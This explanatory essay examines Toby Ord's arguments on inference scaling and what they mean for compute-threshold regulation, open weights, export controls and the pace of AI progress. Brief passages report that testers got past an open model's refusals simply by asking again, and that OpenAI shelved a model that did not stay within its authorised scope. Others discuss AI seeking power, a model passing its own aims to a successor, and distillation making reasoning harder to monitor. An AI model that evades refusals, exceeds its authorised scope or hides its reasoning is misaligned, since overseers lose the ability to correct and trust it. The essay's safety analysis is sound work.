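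Hooker's objection applies most strongly to using a fixed compute threshold alone to decide which models are safe. Heim and Koessler agree that compute isn't enough for that, and want regulators to update the threshold and combine it with other measures. They would use it as a first filter to select models for closer examination. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, that examination will clear it. But a dangerous model below the threshold is never examined, and inference scaling makes this error more common.

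### From "derail" to "potentially undermine"

Ord wrote in his February essay that inference scaling would, among other effects, "derail the current paradigm of AI governance via training compute thresholds". He also objected to simply adding inference to the compute total. He argued that a compute threshold regulates dangerous objects, whereas inference depends on how someone uses the object, so a threshold that included it would be a different and more difficult kind of rule.

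In the October version, Ord wrote that inference scaling would "potentially undermine" measures that rely on training compute, and he changed the heading's verb to "complicate". He kept the 10^24 example and its numbers, dropped the 0.7 formula, and mentioned the plateaus earlier in the argument. He also added a passage explaining why regulators need not abandon thresholds. Models with a lot of training compute benefit from inference too, and the most capable models will probably still be those that use large amounts of compute.

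The mechanism is the same in both versions, so the main change is in what Ord thinks regulators should do. The later conclusion fits the evidence better. A tenfold jump in effective training compute is well supported and large enough to put many models on the wrong side of a threshold. A thousandfold jump would make the threshold almost meaningless, but nobody has demonstrated one for a single model.

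### Proposals for repair

In both versions, Ord proposed keeping the 10^26 threshold for ordinary models and adding a lower one, such as 10^24, for models whose post-training lets them make good use of long reasoning. He warned that this would add complexity and blur a clear boundary. By late 2026 nearly every leading model is a reasoning model, so the lower threshold would in practice replace the higher one. It would cover gpt-oss-120b, which took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but not gpt-oss-20b, which took about 5 × 10^23. It would also miss the gains from brute force, since repeated attempts improve the results of models with no special post-training.

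Regulators could instead test abilities directly, with a stated inference budget. Ord suggests that they assume a significant budget, because a model's performance in a single pass without written reasoning would understate the risk. The choice of budget affects the results. GPT-6 Astra, for example, solved more of the Erdős conjectures when Epoch AI allowed it more attempts and larger budgets. A regulator could set the largest budget at what a determined criminal group could afford and also test at several smaller ones. If scores are still rising at the largest budget, the test has not found the model's limit.

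Tests of this kind address the problem Ord raises more directly than any compute figure does. But they come late, because they need a finished or nearly finished model. They also need good tasks, which are scarce for the longest and most dangerous work. They would work better alongside a compute threshold, which gives early warning, than as a replacement for it.

The EU already has most of the legal powers it needs to look beyond training compute. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model counts as posing systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, whatever its training compute. Training compute above 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model qualifies, which the developer can try to rebut with evidence such as benchmark results. The Commission won't accept safeguards as a rebuttal, because it considers the underlying risk still present. It can also designate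 a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. A developer can ask for a reassessment six months after designation.

The European Commission explains in a footnote that a developer must notify it only when a model crosses a training-compute threshold, unless the Commission adds other criteria through a further legal act. The developer of Ord's 10^24 model would therefore have no duty to report it, even if the model matched the best in the world, and the Commission would have to discover it independently. Article 51 allows the Commission to change the threshold and add benchmarks, so it could require notification from any developer whose model passes a set score at a set inference budget. California's regulators could not make such a change under SB 53, as Ord notes, so the legislature would have to amend the law.

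The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that companies can sign to help show they comply with the AI Act, already takes inference into account. According to Ord, it requires developers of the most advanced models to account for inference compute. It also lists a change in inference compute as one possible reason for a developer to run additional light evaluations. These provisions should improve the assessment of models the law already covers, but they don't help regulators find models below the training-compute threshold.

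Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), propose regulating the company instead of the model. A rule might apply to any company that spends more than a certain amount on AI research and development. The company could then move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning or inference without changing its legal position. Ord thinks the case for this approach may grow stronger if companies keep their best models in-house, where rules triggered by a product's release don't apply.

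Company-based rules would suit the few developers that build the leading models, and SB 53's revenue test is a step in that direction. They would not cover a small group that downloads an open-weight model and runs it with enormous amounts of inference on a handful of tasks. For that case, regulators would need to assess what the model could do with that much inference before its developer released it.

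### Pressure to move the line upwards

The debate in Europe during 2026 has mostly been about the opposite problem, that the threshold is too low. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported for the regulatory news service MLex that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 FLOP in the following months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, which was based on 2023 technology, but it had not committed to doing so. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine companies that break the rules.

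Raising the threshold would reduce the burden on developers whose models are no longer unusual, but it would also widen the gap that Ord describes. If the threshold moved to 10^26 FLOP, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP and given 30 times the inference could perform like a model at the new threshold, and its developer would not have to notify anyone. The Commission could reasonably raise the threshold if it also required notification based on tests with a stated inference budget.

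SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether the legislature should update the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. These reviews give the state a regular chance to reconsider its training-compute threshold.

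## What this means for who gets powerful AI

Besides discussing training-compute thresholds, Ord predicts who will be able to use the most capable models and how far governments will be able to control their spread. If each answer costs much more to produce, having a trained model matters less and having chips to run it on matters more.

### Open weights and stolen weights

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, or steals a closed one, avoids the cost of training it but still has to pay to run it. Ord told 80,000 Hours that releasing open weights was becoming a "bring your own compute" arrangement. In his February 2025 essay, he considered a scenario in which training stalls at GPT-4's level while the inference used for each answer grows 100-fold. A thief would then save only the cost of training a GPT-4-class model, which was falling about fourfold a year, and would face a much larger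 bill for running it.

Ord's rough figures for a GPT-4-class model, 10^25 operations for pretraining and 10^15 for an ordinary answer, show who benefits from free weights.

| Use of the model | Compute to run it | Share of total compute that free weights save |
|---|---|---|
| Ten billion ordinary answers | 10^25 | 50% |
| Ten billion answers with 100 times the inference | 10^27 | 1% |
| Ten thousand answers with 100 times the inference | 10^21 | 99.99% |

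Once inference has grown 100-fold, a company that wants to serve the public gains little from having a model's weights, but someone who needs only a few thousand very good answers still saves nearly the whole cost. In October 2025, Ord softened his claim, saying that weights would matter only somewhat less, and made an exception for people who need few answers. His example was someone seeking information needed to obtain chemical or biological weapons. Such a person can afford heavy inference on a few questions, so more models become capable enough to be dangerous.

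This exception is stronger than Ord suggested in the earlier interview, where he noted that an actor with enough compute to boost a weak model might be able to train a strong one anyway. Ten thousand heavily boosted answers take one ten-thousandth of the compute that pretraining does, so many people who could never afford the training could afford the answers.

The general claim also depends on running costs being much larger than training costs. In a discussion thread with Tremlett, Ord suggested a 3:1:2 split of compute between pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference. On that split, training takes two-thirds of the compute, so a thief who ran the model as heavily as its developer did would still avoid most of the cost. Ord also acknowledged that the weights contain the developer's work on keeping the model coherent over long stretches of reasoning.

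His calculation omits another benefit of having a model's weights. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that the US government can run OpenAI's gpt-oss models on classified systems cut off from outside networks, without a relationship with OpenAI or a usage policy to negotiate. The government's conflict with Anthropic, which enforced its policies and brought a legal challenge, could not arise over a model whose weights the government controls. A government might want this independence even if each answer costs a lot.

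### How far open models lag behind

The best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. On its index, which combines many benchmarks, the gap is 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the lag has widened slightly since October 2025.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyberattack skills, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The best open model in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on 70 short tasks, and Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months old, on a longer simulated attack. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3,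 was six to seven months behind on a separate cyber index in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, so it is unclear whether the gap is still closing.

The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers are less likely to have seen, and concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as the public ones show. The post also warns that private testers often use outside hosting companies, which may run open models badly and make the gap look larger. Interconnects adds that standard tests run models in a simple set-up rather than in the coding tools they were trained to use.

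In AISI's longer test, extra inference didn't make up for a weaker model, which suggests that access to better weights still matters. The test simulates a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, and each run could use up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

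The open models were cheap to run up to that limit. At the developers' advertised prices, a full 100-million-token run cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Few attackers would find $46 a serious obstacle. The Opus prices include whatever profit Anthropic makes, so they overstate the difference in compute.

Ord's exception already has a practical example. Browser makers often publish the code that fixes a security flaw before users receive the update, so an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. Epoch AI reported on 29 October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for Firefox into working one-click attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. At the price AISI estimated for GLM-5.2, $1,000 would buy about two billion tokens. That would be far too expensive for an ordinary question, but a working attack might be well worth the money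 to a criminal.

*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) concludes more broadly that inference scaling shrinks the gap between closed and open models and may lead malicious users to choose open models instead of trying to defeat the safeguards on closed ones. The claim about the gap is doubtful, because closed models also benefit from extra inference and Epoch AI's figures show no overall narrowing in 2026. But an attacker only needs a model that is good enough. Once a model's weights are public, anyone can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw the copies. Often the safeguards don't even need to be removed. AISI overcame DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, another Chinese open model, helped testers with offensive cyber work without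 objecting.

The size of the newest open models limits who can run them privately. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tom Tunguz. Stored at one byte each, they would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, so most users will rely on a hosting company. This supports Ord's point about bringing your own compute, but the barrier may not last. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer's graphics card matched the leading models from a year or less before.

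### Better answers for people who can pay

With inference scaling, a company can spend 1,000 times as much on a hard problem as on an easy one, so customers with more money can buy better answers. Ord told 80,000 Hours that anyone could once use the best AI system in the world for $20 a month, and he compared this to Andy Warhol's remark that the president and a person on the street drink the same Coke. He said this ended when OpenAI introduced a tier that cost ten times as much.

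Whether developers keep adding such tiers depends on how many people buy them. Suppose a company has 1,000 customers paying $20 a month. If 5% of them move up to a $200 tier, the company earns $10,000 a month from that tier, half of what the original 1,000 paid. If 20% move up, it earns $40,000, and if 20% of those then pay $2,000, it earns another $80,000. Ord didn't know which pattern would hold, and thought the answer might determine whether heavy inference was profitable at all.

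Developers still charge much more for their best models. Tunguz's *Jevons to Veblen* quotes Anthropic's April 2026 description of a new model as "very expensive to serve", and mentions speculation that it would cost five or six times as much as existing models. But slightly weaker models cost far less. Tunguz estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 offer 96% of the best models' intelligence for 40% of the cost, and that the cheapest useful models offer 84% for 1% to 5% of the cost. OpenAI says that GPT-6.1 Sol comes close to GPT-6 Astra at about a fifth of the cost.

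Percentages of "intelligence" come from benchmark scores, which may not reflect large differences on the hardest work. The missing 4% could include the proof or security flaw that a customer needs to find. Ord expects extra inference to help most with long tasks and tasks whose answers a computer can check, so wealthy customers should gain a larger advantage in mathematics and programming than in everyday questions.

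These advantages are also temporary. Denain estimates for Epoch AI that the price of a given ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. At that rate, someone who pays ten times the normal price gets an ability 12 to 17 months before it is available at the normal price, and someone who pays 100 times the normal price gets it two to three years early. A year's lead could be worth a lot to a trading firm or an army, but getting an ability late is much less serious than never getting it.

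Developers also deny some customers access, however much they would pay. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get Astra's full cyber abilities. Ord's argument doesn't cover this source of inequality, because OpenAI is trying to prevent misuse, not to recover its running costs. The restriction also widens the difference between closed and open models, because a company can't restrict access to weights it has published.

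Ord worries most about people who can use powerful AI without buying access. A company could use a million times the normal amount of inference on a question important to its own plans, or its government might ask it to do so. Public price lists would not show this use, and many existing rules apply only after a company releases a model.

### Room for smaller companies

Ord compares the traditional AI business to software. Writing a word processor is expensive but each extra copy costs almost nothing, so the company with the most customers can charge the least, and only a few companies survive. With heavy inference, the business becomes more like selling hammers, where most of the cost is in making each one.

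Ord expects inference scaling to leave more room for smaller companies, because it raises the cost of serving each customer. Suppose two companies each spend 10 units on training, and one has 100 customers while the other has ten. If each customer costs 1 unit to serve, the larger company's average cost is 1.1 units per customer and the smaller company's is 2, or 82% more. If each customer costs 10 units to serve, the averages are 10.1 and 11, so the smaller company's is only 9% more. A customer might well accept that difference for a product that suits them better.

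Competition has increased since then. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks that raised Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion, whereas nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, which caused such alarm in January 2025. But Anthropic's revenue also shows how much business the leading developers have kept. The new competitors aren't small either, since training a model with trillions of parameters takes a great deal of compute.

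Training costs still seem to shape the business. Dean Ball, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), argues that developers make their profits in the few months after a release, before rivals catch up and margins shrink. Every week of delay therefore cuts into those profits, as expected in a business with large fixed costs. A company whose costs came mostly from answering customers would lose less from a delay, because it would save much of that money while its product was off the market.

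Smaller companies might instead enter the market by using other people's models. Ball's description suggests that a model loses its premium within months, and open weights let a hosting company skip training. Tunguz argues that a start-up can succeed by offering one combination of price and quality that a large developer can't match. This part of the market fits Ord's prediction better than the market for leading models does.

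Ord's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that chip makers would get more of the profit, since many companies would sell similar models and all of them would need scarce hardware. Ord broadly agreed, noting that several strong developers compete to sell models while one main company controls the most powerful chips. In June 2026 Epoch AI reported that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply. A shortage helps anyone who already has chips, including the largest cloud companies, so the trend that weakens one cause of concentration may strengthen another.

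### Chips, data centres and export controls

Developers usually train a large model in one place, because thousands of chips must exchange information very quickly, but they can spread inference over many sites. Ord gives the example of ten virtual employees who each write a report and an eleventh who picks the best. The ten can work in different data centres because they don't need to exchange information.

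Ord expects this to weaken several ways of controlling AI. Governments could no longer find every important system by watching the largest data centres, and more companies could supply the necessary compute. He therefore thinks export controls on chips, and know-your-customer rules requiring cloud companies to check who rents from them, would do less to limit the spread of AI. Governments would also have less bargaining power over developers. A developer that needs a power station beside its data centre needs official approval, and Ord told 80,000 Hours that the US government could have asked for more transparency in return, but seemed to have approved the projects without asking for much.

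At the chip speed the European Commission assumes, 100 Nvidia H100s would produce the ten thousand heavily boosted answers in the table above in less than six hours. Real inference often uses chips less efficiently, but even if the job took ten times as long, it would finish in under three days. A cloud company would have little reason to notice a rental of that size, and requiring export licences for large shipments wouldn't prevent it.

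Wide use would take many more chips. Ten billion answers at 100 times the inference would occupy 100,000 H100s for nearly eight months. A country that can't import chips in large numbers could still use a powerful model for a few military or scientific problems, but it would struggle to offer the model to its whole economy. Inference scaling therefore makes chip controls less effective at stopping a small group from misusing AI, but more effective at limiting how widely a rival country can use it. Ord's prediction leaves out this second effect.

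Chips are also easier to control than weights. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) explains that agencies write export controls as thresholds, enforce them by licensing shipments and audit them by inspecting infrastructure. These methods need a physical product. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) observes that export controls such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among exporting countries, work reasonably well when officials can trace the object. Nobody can trace a file that thousands of people have copied. Even if chip controls weaken, they may remain stronger than any rule about open weights.

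Companies have not yet moved away from very large sites. The biggest cloud companies' capital spending has quadrupled since GPT-4's release, according to Epoch AI, and Ball writes of $100 billion data centres that make financial sense only if developers can sell to customers around the world. Ball's remark suggests that companies are building giant sites for inference as well as training. Ord shows that they could spread inference across smaller sites, but they may not, because a large site may still be cheaper to run than many small ones. As long as companies keep using very large sites, a government that watches those sites will see much of the world's AI compute, though not the 100 rented chips that a criminal group needs.

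Ord still saw a use for know-your-customer rules, because cloud companies own many of the chips and know who rents them. But to catch a small, dangerous job, a cloud company would have to consider what a customer was doing as well as how much compute they used.

### Slow adoption by firms

In his December 2025 essay on agents' costs, Ord predicted that real-world use would lag behind METR's time-horizon trend "by increasingly large amounts", because the longest tasks would be possible before they were affordable. Adoption has grown more slowly than agents' capabilities. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026, together show that the share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on the same Census Bureau question. If time horizons double every four months,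 they quadruple in that time.

This is weak evidence for Ord's explanation. A firm that doesn't use AI is unlikely to be waiting for the most expensive agents to become cheaper, since it could buy a good model for very little. The Census figure also counts firms, not how much work they give to AI. Anthropic's revenue and the growing demand for tokens suggest existing users are increasing their use much faster than new firms are starting. A reanalysis of METR's public data found that time horizons grew almost as fast when spending per task was limited to 1/32 of what a human would cost, so high prices explain little of the gap at the frontier.

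Reliability may matter more than price. *Agent economics*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, combines real inference prices with Ord's original assumption that agents fail at a constant rate. Under that assumption, the cost of a success grows exponentially with task length. The post therefore concludes that falling prices barely extend the range of tasks worth giving to an agent, and that only better reliability extends it much.

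The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption of a constant failure rate, which Ord has since given up. Under that assumption, if an agent's attempt costs 3% of what a person would charge and checking the result is free, the agent is cheaper for tasks up to about five times its 50% time horizon. Making it ten times cheaper extends this only to about eight times. With the falling failure rate that Hamilton found (k = 0.6), the corresponding limits are about 15 and 35 times. Lower prices help much more in that case, though longer time horizons still extend the limit in direct proportion.

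Few firms can check results for free, and cheaper models don't reduce the cost of checking. Benchmarks may also make agents look more useful to firms than they are, since Ord's warning in his thread with Tremlett that scores have become less representative applies to most office work. If a firm's work is hard to check, agents may have improved much less for its purposes than METR's trend suggests, even if they cost almost nothing to run.

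## What this means for the pace of progress and risk

Inference scaling could delay or hasten the effects of very capable AI, depending on where companies use the extra compute. If they use it to answer customers, each new level of ability starts out expensive and spreads as its price falls. If they use it internally to train the next model, abilities could improve faster than before, and outsiders might not notice. Ord examined each case separately in October 2025, though he expects companies to do both.

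### Fewer copies at launch

Once a company has trained a leading model, it can run it on the same chips. Ord quotes an estimate by Dario Amodei of Anthropic that those chips could run "millions" of copies at once. The number of copies partly determines a new model's immediate effect on the world.

Ord's figures for a GPT-4-class model give a similar result. Each token takes about 10^12 operations, so a copy that writes 50 tokens a second needs 5 × 10^13 operations a second. At half their peak speed, 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips could run about a million such copies. If each task takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips can do only 1% as many tasks.

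The company could run 10,000 copies at the old speed, or a million copies that each take 100 times as long. Amodei estimates that current systems work at 10 to 100 times human speed. After a hundredfold slowdown, they would work at between a tenth of human speed and full human speed.

### What the first human-level systems might cost

In May 2025, Ord gave 80,000 Hours a hypothetical example in which AI must advance two GPT generations beyond GPT-4 to transform the world. A system that reached that level through pretraining larger models might cost $1 an hour to run, while one that reached it entirely through inference would cost $10,000 an hour.

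The factor of 10,000 fits his other estimates. He estimates that matching one GPT generation by scaling inference takes about 1,000 times as much inference compute. But pretraining a model with 100 times the compute would also have made each token take about ten times as much compute to generate. Scaling inference therefore takes about 100 times as much inference compute as scaling pretraining for one generation, and about 10,000 times as much for two.

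A system that did human-level work for ten cents an hour would immediately threaten all kinds of jobs, but at $10,000 an hour it might change very little at first. Ord expects the price would then fall to $5,000, $2,000 and $1,000, attracting new groups of users at each step. Governments and safety researchers could study the system before it was cheap enough to transform the economy. He suggests that even at $1 million an hour, a six-hour demonstration to the United Nations General Assembly could be worth its $6 million cost.

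The length of this warning period depends on how fast prices fall. If they fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, as Denain estimates, a system that starts at $10,000 an hour would cost the same as a software engineer paid $120 an hour in about two to three years. Ord warned that prices will eventually stop falling, possibly while the system is still too expensive for almost every task.

The evidence is mixed on whether there is a period when AI can do a task but costs more than a person. There was one on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, where OpenAI's preview of o3 cost far more than a person, but it lasted at most fifteen months. There seems to have been none on METR's software tasks, where typical successful runs cost a few per cent of the human price even near each model's limit. The software tasks are stronger evidence because they are closer to paid work than the puzzles, although their price excludes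 failed attempts and checking.

Wiblin pointed out a safety benefit in the same interview. If the first superhuman system were very expensive to run and wanted to seize power, there might not be enough compute in the world to run the copies it needed. Ord agreed, but the protection would last only until prices fell, and it would be weaker against harms that need only a few copies, because those could run on a small number of rented chips.

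### Using inference to train the next model

A company can also run an existing model at length to produce better training data. It could have the model write many proofs and computer programs, test them, and add the best to the pretraining data for the next base model. In subjects where a computer can't check the answers, the model could write and heavily edit essays, then assess them for originality and accuracy. The model could also filter out the worst existing human text. Ord thinks this would mainly let companies resume scaling pretraining.

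Ord sees more potential in iterated distillation and amplification. A developer gives a model more inference so that it performs better (amplification), trains a new model to perform as well without the extra inference (distillation), and then repeats the process with the new model. Several researchers arrived at the idea independently, including Paul Christiano, who proposed it as a way to make AI safer. The best-known example is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built to play Go.

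AlphaGo Zero began with a neural network with random weights. For a given position, the network predicted the moves a skilled player would choose and estimated the current player's chance of winning. DeepMind then had two copies play 25,000 games against each other with the help of a search procedure. Before each move, the procedure explored possible continuations, calling the network thousands of times to decide which lines to follow and how good the resulting positions were. The network played better with search than alone.

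DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves it had chosen with search and the actual winners of the games. The improved network was weaker than the old network with search, but stronger than the old network alone. It also made the search more effective, so the next 25,000 games were better played. Ord calculates from the total of 29 million games that DeepMind repeated this about 1,160 times. Over 40 days, that is one round every 50 minutes.

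In Ord's account, AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, within 36 hours, and by 72 hours was beating it by 100 games to none. He gives these Elo ratings, which measure playing strength from the results of games:

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search, after 40 days | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Zero without search | 3,055 |
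| Best human players | low 3,000s |

Ord uses the rating of 3,055 to show how much ability distillation can build into a network's immediate judgement. The rating also shows a limit, because after more than a thousand rounds the network without search was roughly as good as a top professional, and superhuman play still depended on search. A 400-point lead on the Elo scale means odds of ten to one, so the 2,130-point gap means odds of about 200,000 to one in favour of the version with search.

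If language models followed the same pattern, human-level ability could become cheap to run while superhuman ability stayed expensive. The warning period would then remain only for superhuman systems.

### Whether the method would work for language models

For a language model, amplification would mean letting it reason at length. The developer would then train a new model to give the same final answers immediately. Ord told 80,000 Hours that a company might produce a new model this way every hour or so, and that the result could be an "explosive improvement in capabilities". Reports suggest that OpenAI may have used many runs of o1 to generate training data for o3, which would resemble a single round of this process.

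The compute needed would not rule this out. If each round used a million answers, each with 100 times the ordinary inference, a GPT-4-class model would need 10^23 operations per round, or 1% of its pretraining compute. A thousand rounds would take 10^26, about half the estimate for GPT-4.5. But nobody outside the companies knows whether a million answers is enough for a round, and the total leaves out the compute for distillation.

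Ord has several reasons for doubt. In Go, the rules determine the winner, and a program can play any number of games. Mathematics and programming also have checkable answers, but much other work doesn't. Ord's example is an email meant to persuade a regulator, since a company can't send 10,000 versions and see which succeed. The process might also stall after the first round, need a larger model each time or take years of engineering. He noted in October 2025 that developers had not visibly made it work for language models.

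In May 2025 he put the chance that the method would work exactly as described at "less than 50%", and then at perhaps 10%. He thought some related method was more likely to succeed and called that possibility substantial. These are his guesses, and he offered no calculation to support them.

Outsiders can look for signs of success in how well a language model answers without writing any reasoning, which is the counterpart of AlphaGo Zero's rating without search. Redwood Research measured the time horizon for such answers doubling about once a year. If companies had a working version of the method, the time horizon should be doubling much more often. However, Redwood could not test models that developers have not released.

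### Models that outsiders cannot see

When companies sold their best model to anyone for $20 a month, the public knew roughly what the companies had. If a company uses its best model only to train the next one, or reserves its most expensive settings for its own staff, the public loses that evidence. Ord told 80,000 Hours that a system could pass the human range of abilities "without anyone knowing".

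Current rules provide limited help. A model that a company improved in this way would probably cross the EU's training-compute threshold, but in Ord's reading the resulting duties apply only when the company places the model on the EU market. He noted that OpenAI had kept deep research, a product that relies on heavy inference, out of the EU. The duty to notify the European Commission in advance could give officials earlier warning, but they could not tell from a compute figure how capable the model was. A company with no plans to sell the model in the EU might not have to notify anyone.

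Two cases from 2026 show how much outsiders can learn about an unreleased model. The public learned from a newspaper report, relayed by Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. On 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many included proofs in Lean, so mathematicians could check those results without using the model, but they could not measure how often it failed or what it could do in other subjects.

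If the public and policymakers can't try the best models because companies keep them secret, they have less reason to change their views on regulation, and the eventual release comes as a greater shock. Governments would also struggle to tell whether progress was speeding up and whether they needed emergency measures. Ord therefore wants companies to disclose what their systems can do now and how they plan to improve them in the near term. In both OpenAI cases, outsiders lacked such disclosure and depended on what the company or its staff chose to reveal.

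Distillation could also make models harder to monitor. In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord called it an "absolute gift" to safety that today's models reason largely in readable English. He argued for a norm against research that would make this reasoning unreadable, and mentioned that models able to think more before they write anything would cause a related problem. Distillation trains models to do this. If it worked very well, developers would have cheaper models but fewer written steps to inspect.

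### Why a faster climb would be more dangerous

Ord described iterated distillation and amplification as arguably a form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. In the July interview he said that this would probably not cause an intelligence explosion, meaning a sudden and enormous rise in ability, though he considered one credible. He expects more gradual progress than older theories did, which imagined a program rewriting its own code overnight. Thousands of researchers would work alongside AI systems that took over more of the work each year, so people would have more chances to notice and correct problems.

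A faster pace would still add risk, partly because AI may speed up work on new abilities more than it speeds up safety research or governance. Society would then be less prepared for each level of ability. Society might also skip the intermediate stages that people usually learn from. Ord contrasts this with cars, which were slow and rare before they were fast and common. If companies made five years of progress in one, the public might never see the model that would have caused serious but manageable harm and prompted new rules.

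Ord also worries that a model with aims of its own, if it helped to build its successor, would have an incentive to give the successor the same aims. Finally, self-improvement could increase the lead of whichever company started first. Normally a company that is a year behind stays about a year behind. If the leader made what used to be five years of progress during that year, its rival would in effect be five years behind, which would encourage racing and concentrate power.

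These dangers are the reverse of the benefits Ord expects when companies use extra inference to serve customers. An expensive system that slowly becomes cheaper provides the intermediate stages that a sudden jump would skip. But both effects could occur if a company improved a model quickly in-house and then released it at a high price. The slow spread would then begin only after the fast, invisible stage had ended.

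### What Ord predicted about timing

If reinforcement learning (RL) has become "too expensive to go much further", as Ord wrote in October 2025, companies will lose one of their main sources of progress, and very capable AI will take longer to arrive. In the February 2026 discussion thread, readers asked when the slowdown would appear. Ord expected "a bit of slowdown this year, though not necessarily much", and "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026".

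Ord expected little slowing in 2026, partly because companies could still increase RL compute about a hundredfold, had a large amount of new compute arriving, and had room to improve their methods. He added that METR's time horizons might keep rising because of greater spending on inference, since a benchmark that doesn't account for cost would not reveal the problem he was describing.

Steady progress to the end of 2026 would be little evidence of a new source of gains, because Ord's forecast already allows for nearly steady progress that year. He has also written that new ways of using compute might arrive as old ones run out, as happened with Moore's law, where a long trend may consist of many shorter ones. But he argues that nobody can rely on this, so people should expect less help from scaling on average.

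In July 2026 he argued that slower growth in compute could also slow progress. Each tenfold increase is already taking longer than the last, and he thinks growth could slow again around 2030. Much of the recent growth came from investors putting in more money and from the chip maker TSMC shifting its factories from phone chips to AI chips. Neither can continue indefinitely, and TSMC can't quickly build ten times as many factories. He also pointed out that human writing grows slowly, so a new year of books adds little to the existing training data.

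Ord separates this forecast from the question of when AI will transform the world. Even if METR's trend continued, he argues, nobody knows what time horizon would correspond to general human-level ability. Because that threshold is unknown, it could also be close, which would allow rapid change. A system that became superhuman in a data centre might still need experience of particular jobs before it could do senior work. Ord guessed that this could add six months to 20 years, depending on the job.

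### Progress so far

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, shows no slowdown up to September 2026. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. Epoch AI put the longer trend at 15 points a year in data to December 2025, and at 14 points a year in a later update covering September 2024 to September 2026. Before April 2024, the index rose about half as fast. METR's time horizons were also reportedly still doubling every few months in November 2026.

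In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) writes that evidence of acceleration has accumulated this year and that opinions changed quickly. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop", and two months later he wrote of "alien tools" that were changing his profession. Wiblin recorded a video about why experts expected AI to take longer, but opinion had begun to reverse before he published it.

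None of this contradicts Ord's February forecast, which allowed for good progress in 2026. It fits less well with his October claim that more compute might no longer produce more intelligence, though rising scores alone can't refute that claim.

Another possibility is that AI will speed up its own development enough to offset weaker returns from compute. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, which is a reason for caution. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that its systems could now do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the priorities, and according to Help Net Security, more than half of the successful attempts at four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human intervention.

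Anthropic has also reported no sustained doubling of its pace, and a 26% share would not be expected to produce one. If Claude did that 26% of the work instantly and the rest went at the old speed, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. To double the pace this way, Claude would have to do half the work instantly. This calculation is rough, because the share may not measure time and AI also helps with work that people lead.

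In July, Ord similarly told 80,000 Hours that programming is only part of AI research, so making it instantaneous "may not actually change the timelines all that much". He sees little evidence that AI can yet decide which questions matter or invent new kinds of model. The jump from under 1% to 26% in six months is a reason not to count on these limits lasting long.

### What would count for or against him by the end of 2027

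Ord never put a number on "appreciable slowing", but in February 2026 he expected the boost that scaling gives to AI progress to halve. The estimates he cites allow a rough calculation of the effect. Training compute grew about fourfold a year (0.60 orders of magnitude), and better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of about three a year (0.48 orders of magnitude). If scores rise in proportion to the sum of the two, halving the contribution from compute would slow progress by a little over a quarter.

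The table projects Epoch AI's index from Astra's score of 167 to the end of 2027, taking 14.5 points a year as the current pace. The third case assumes that AI speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.35.

| Assumption | Share of the current pace | Index at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 100% | 186 |
| The contribution of compute halves | 72% | 181 |
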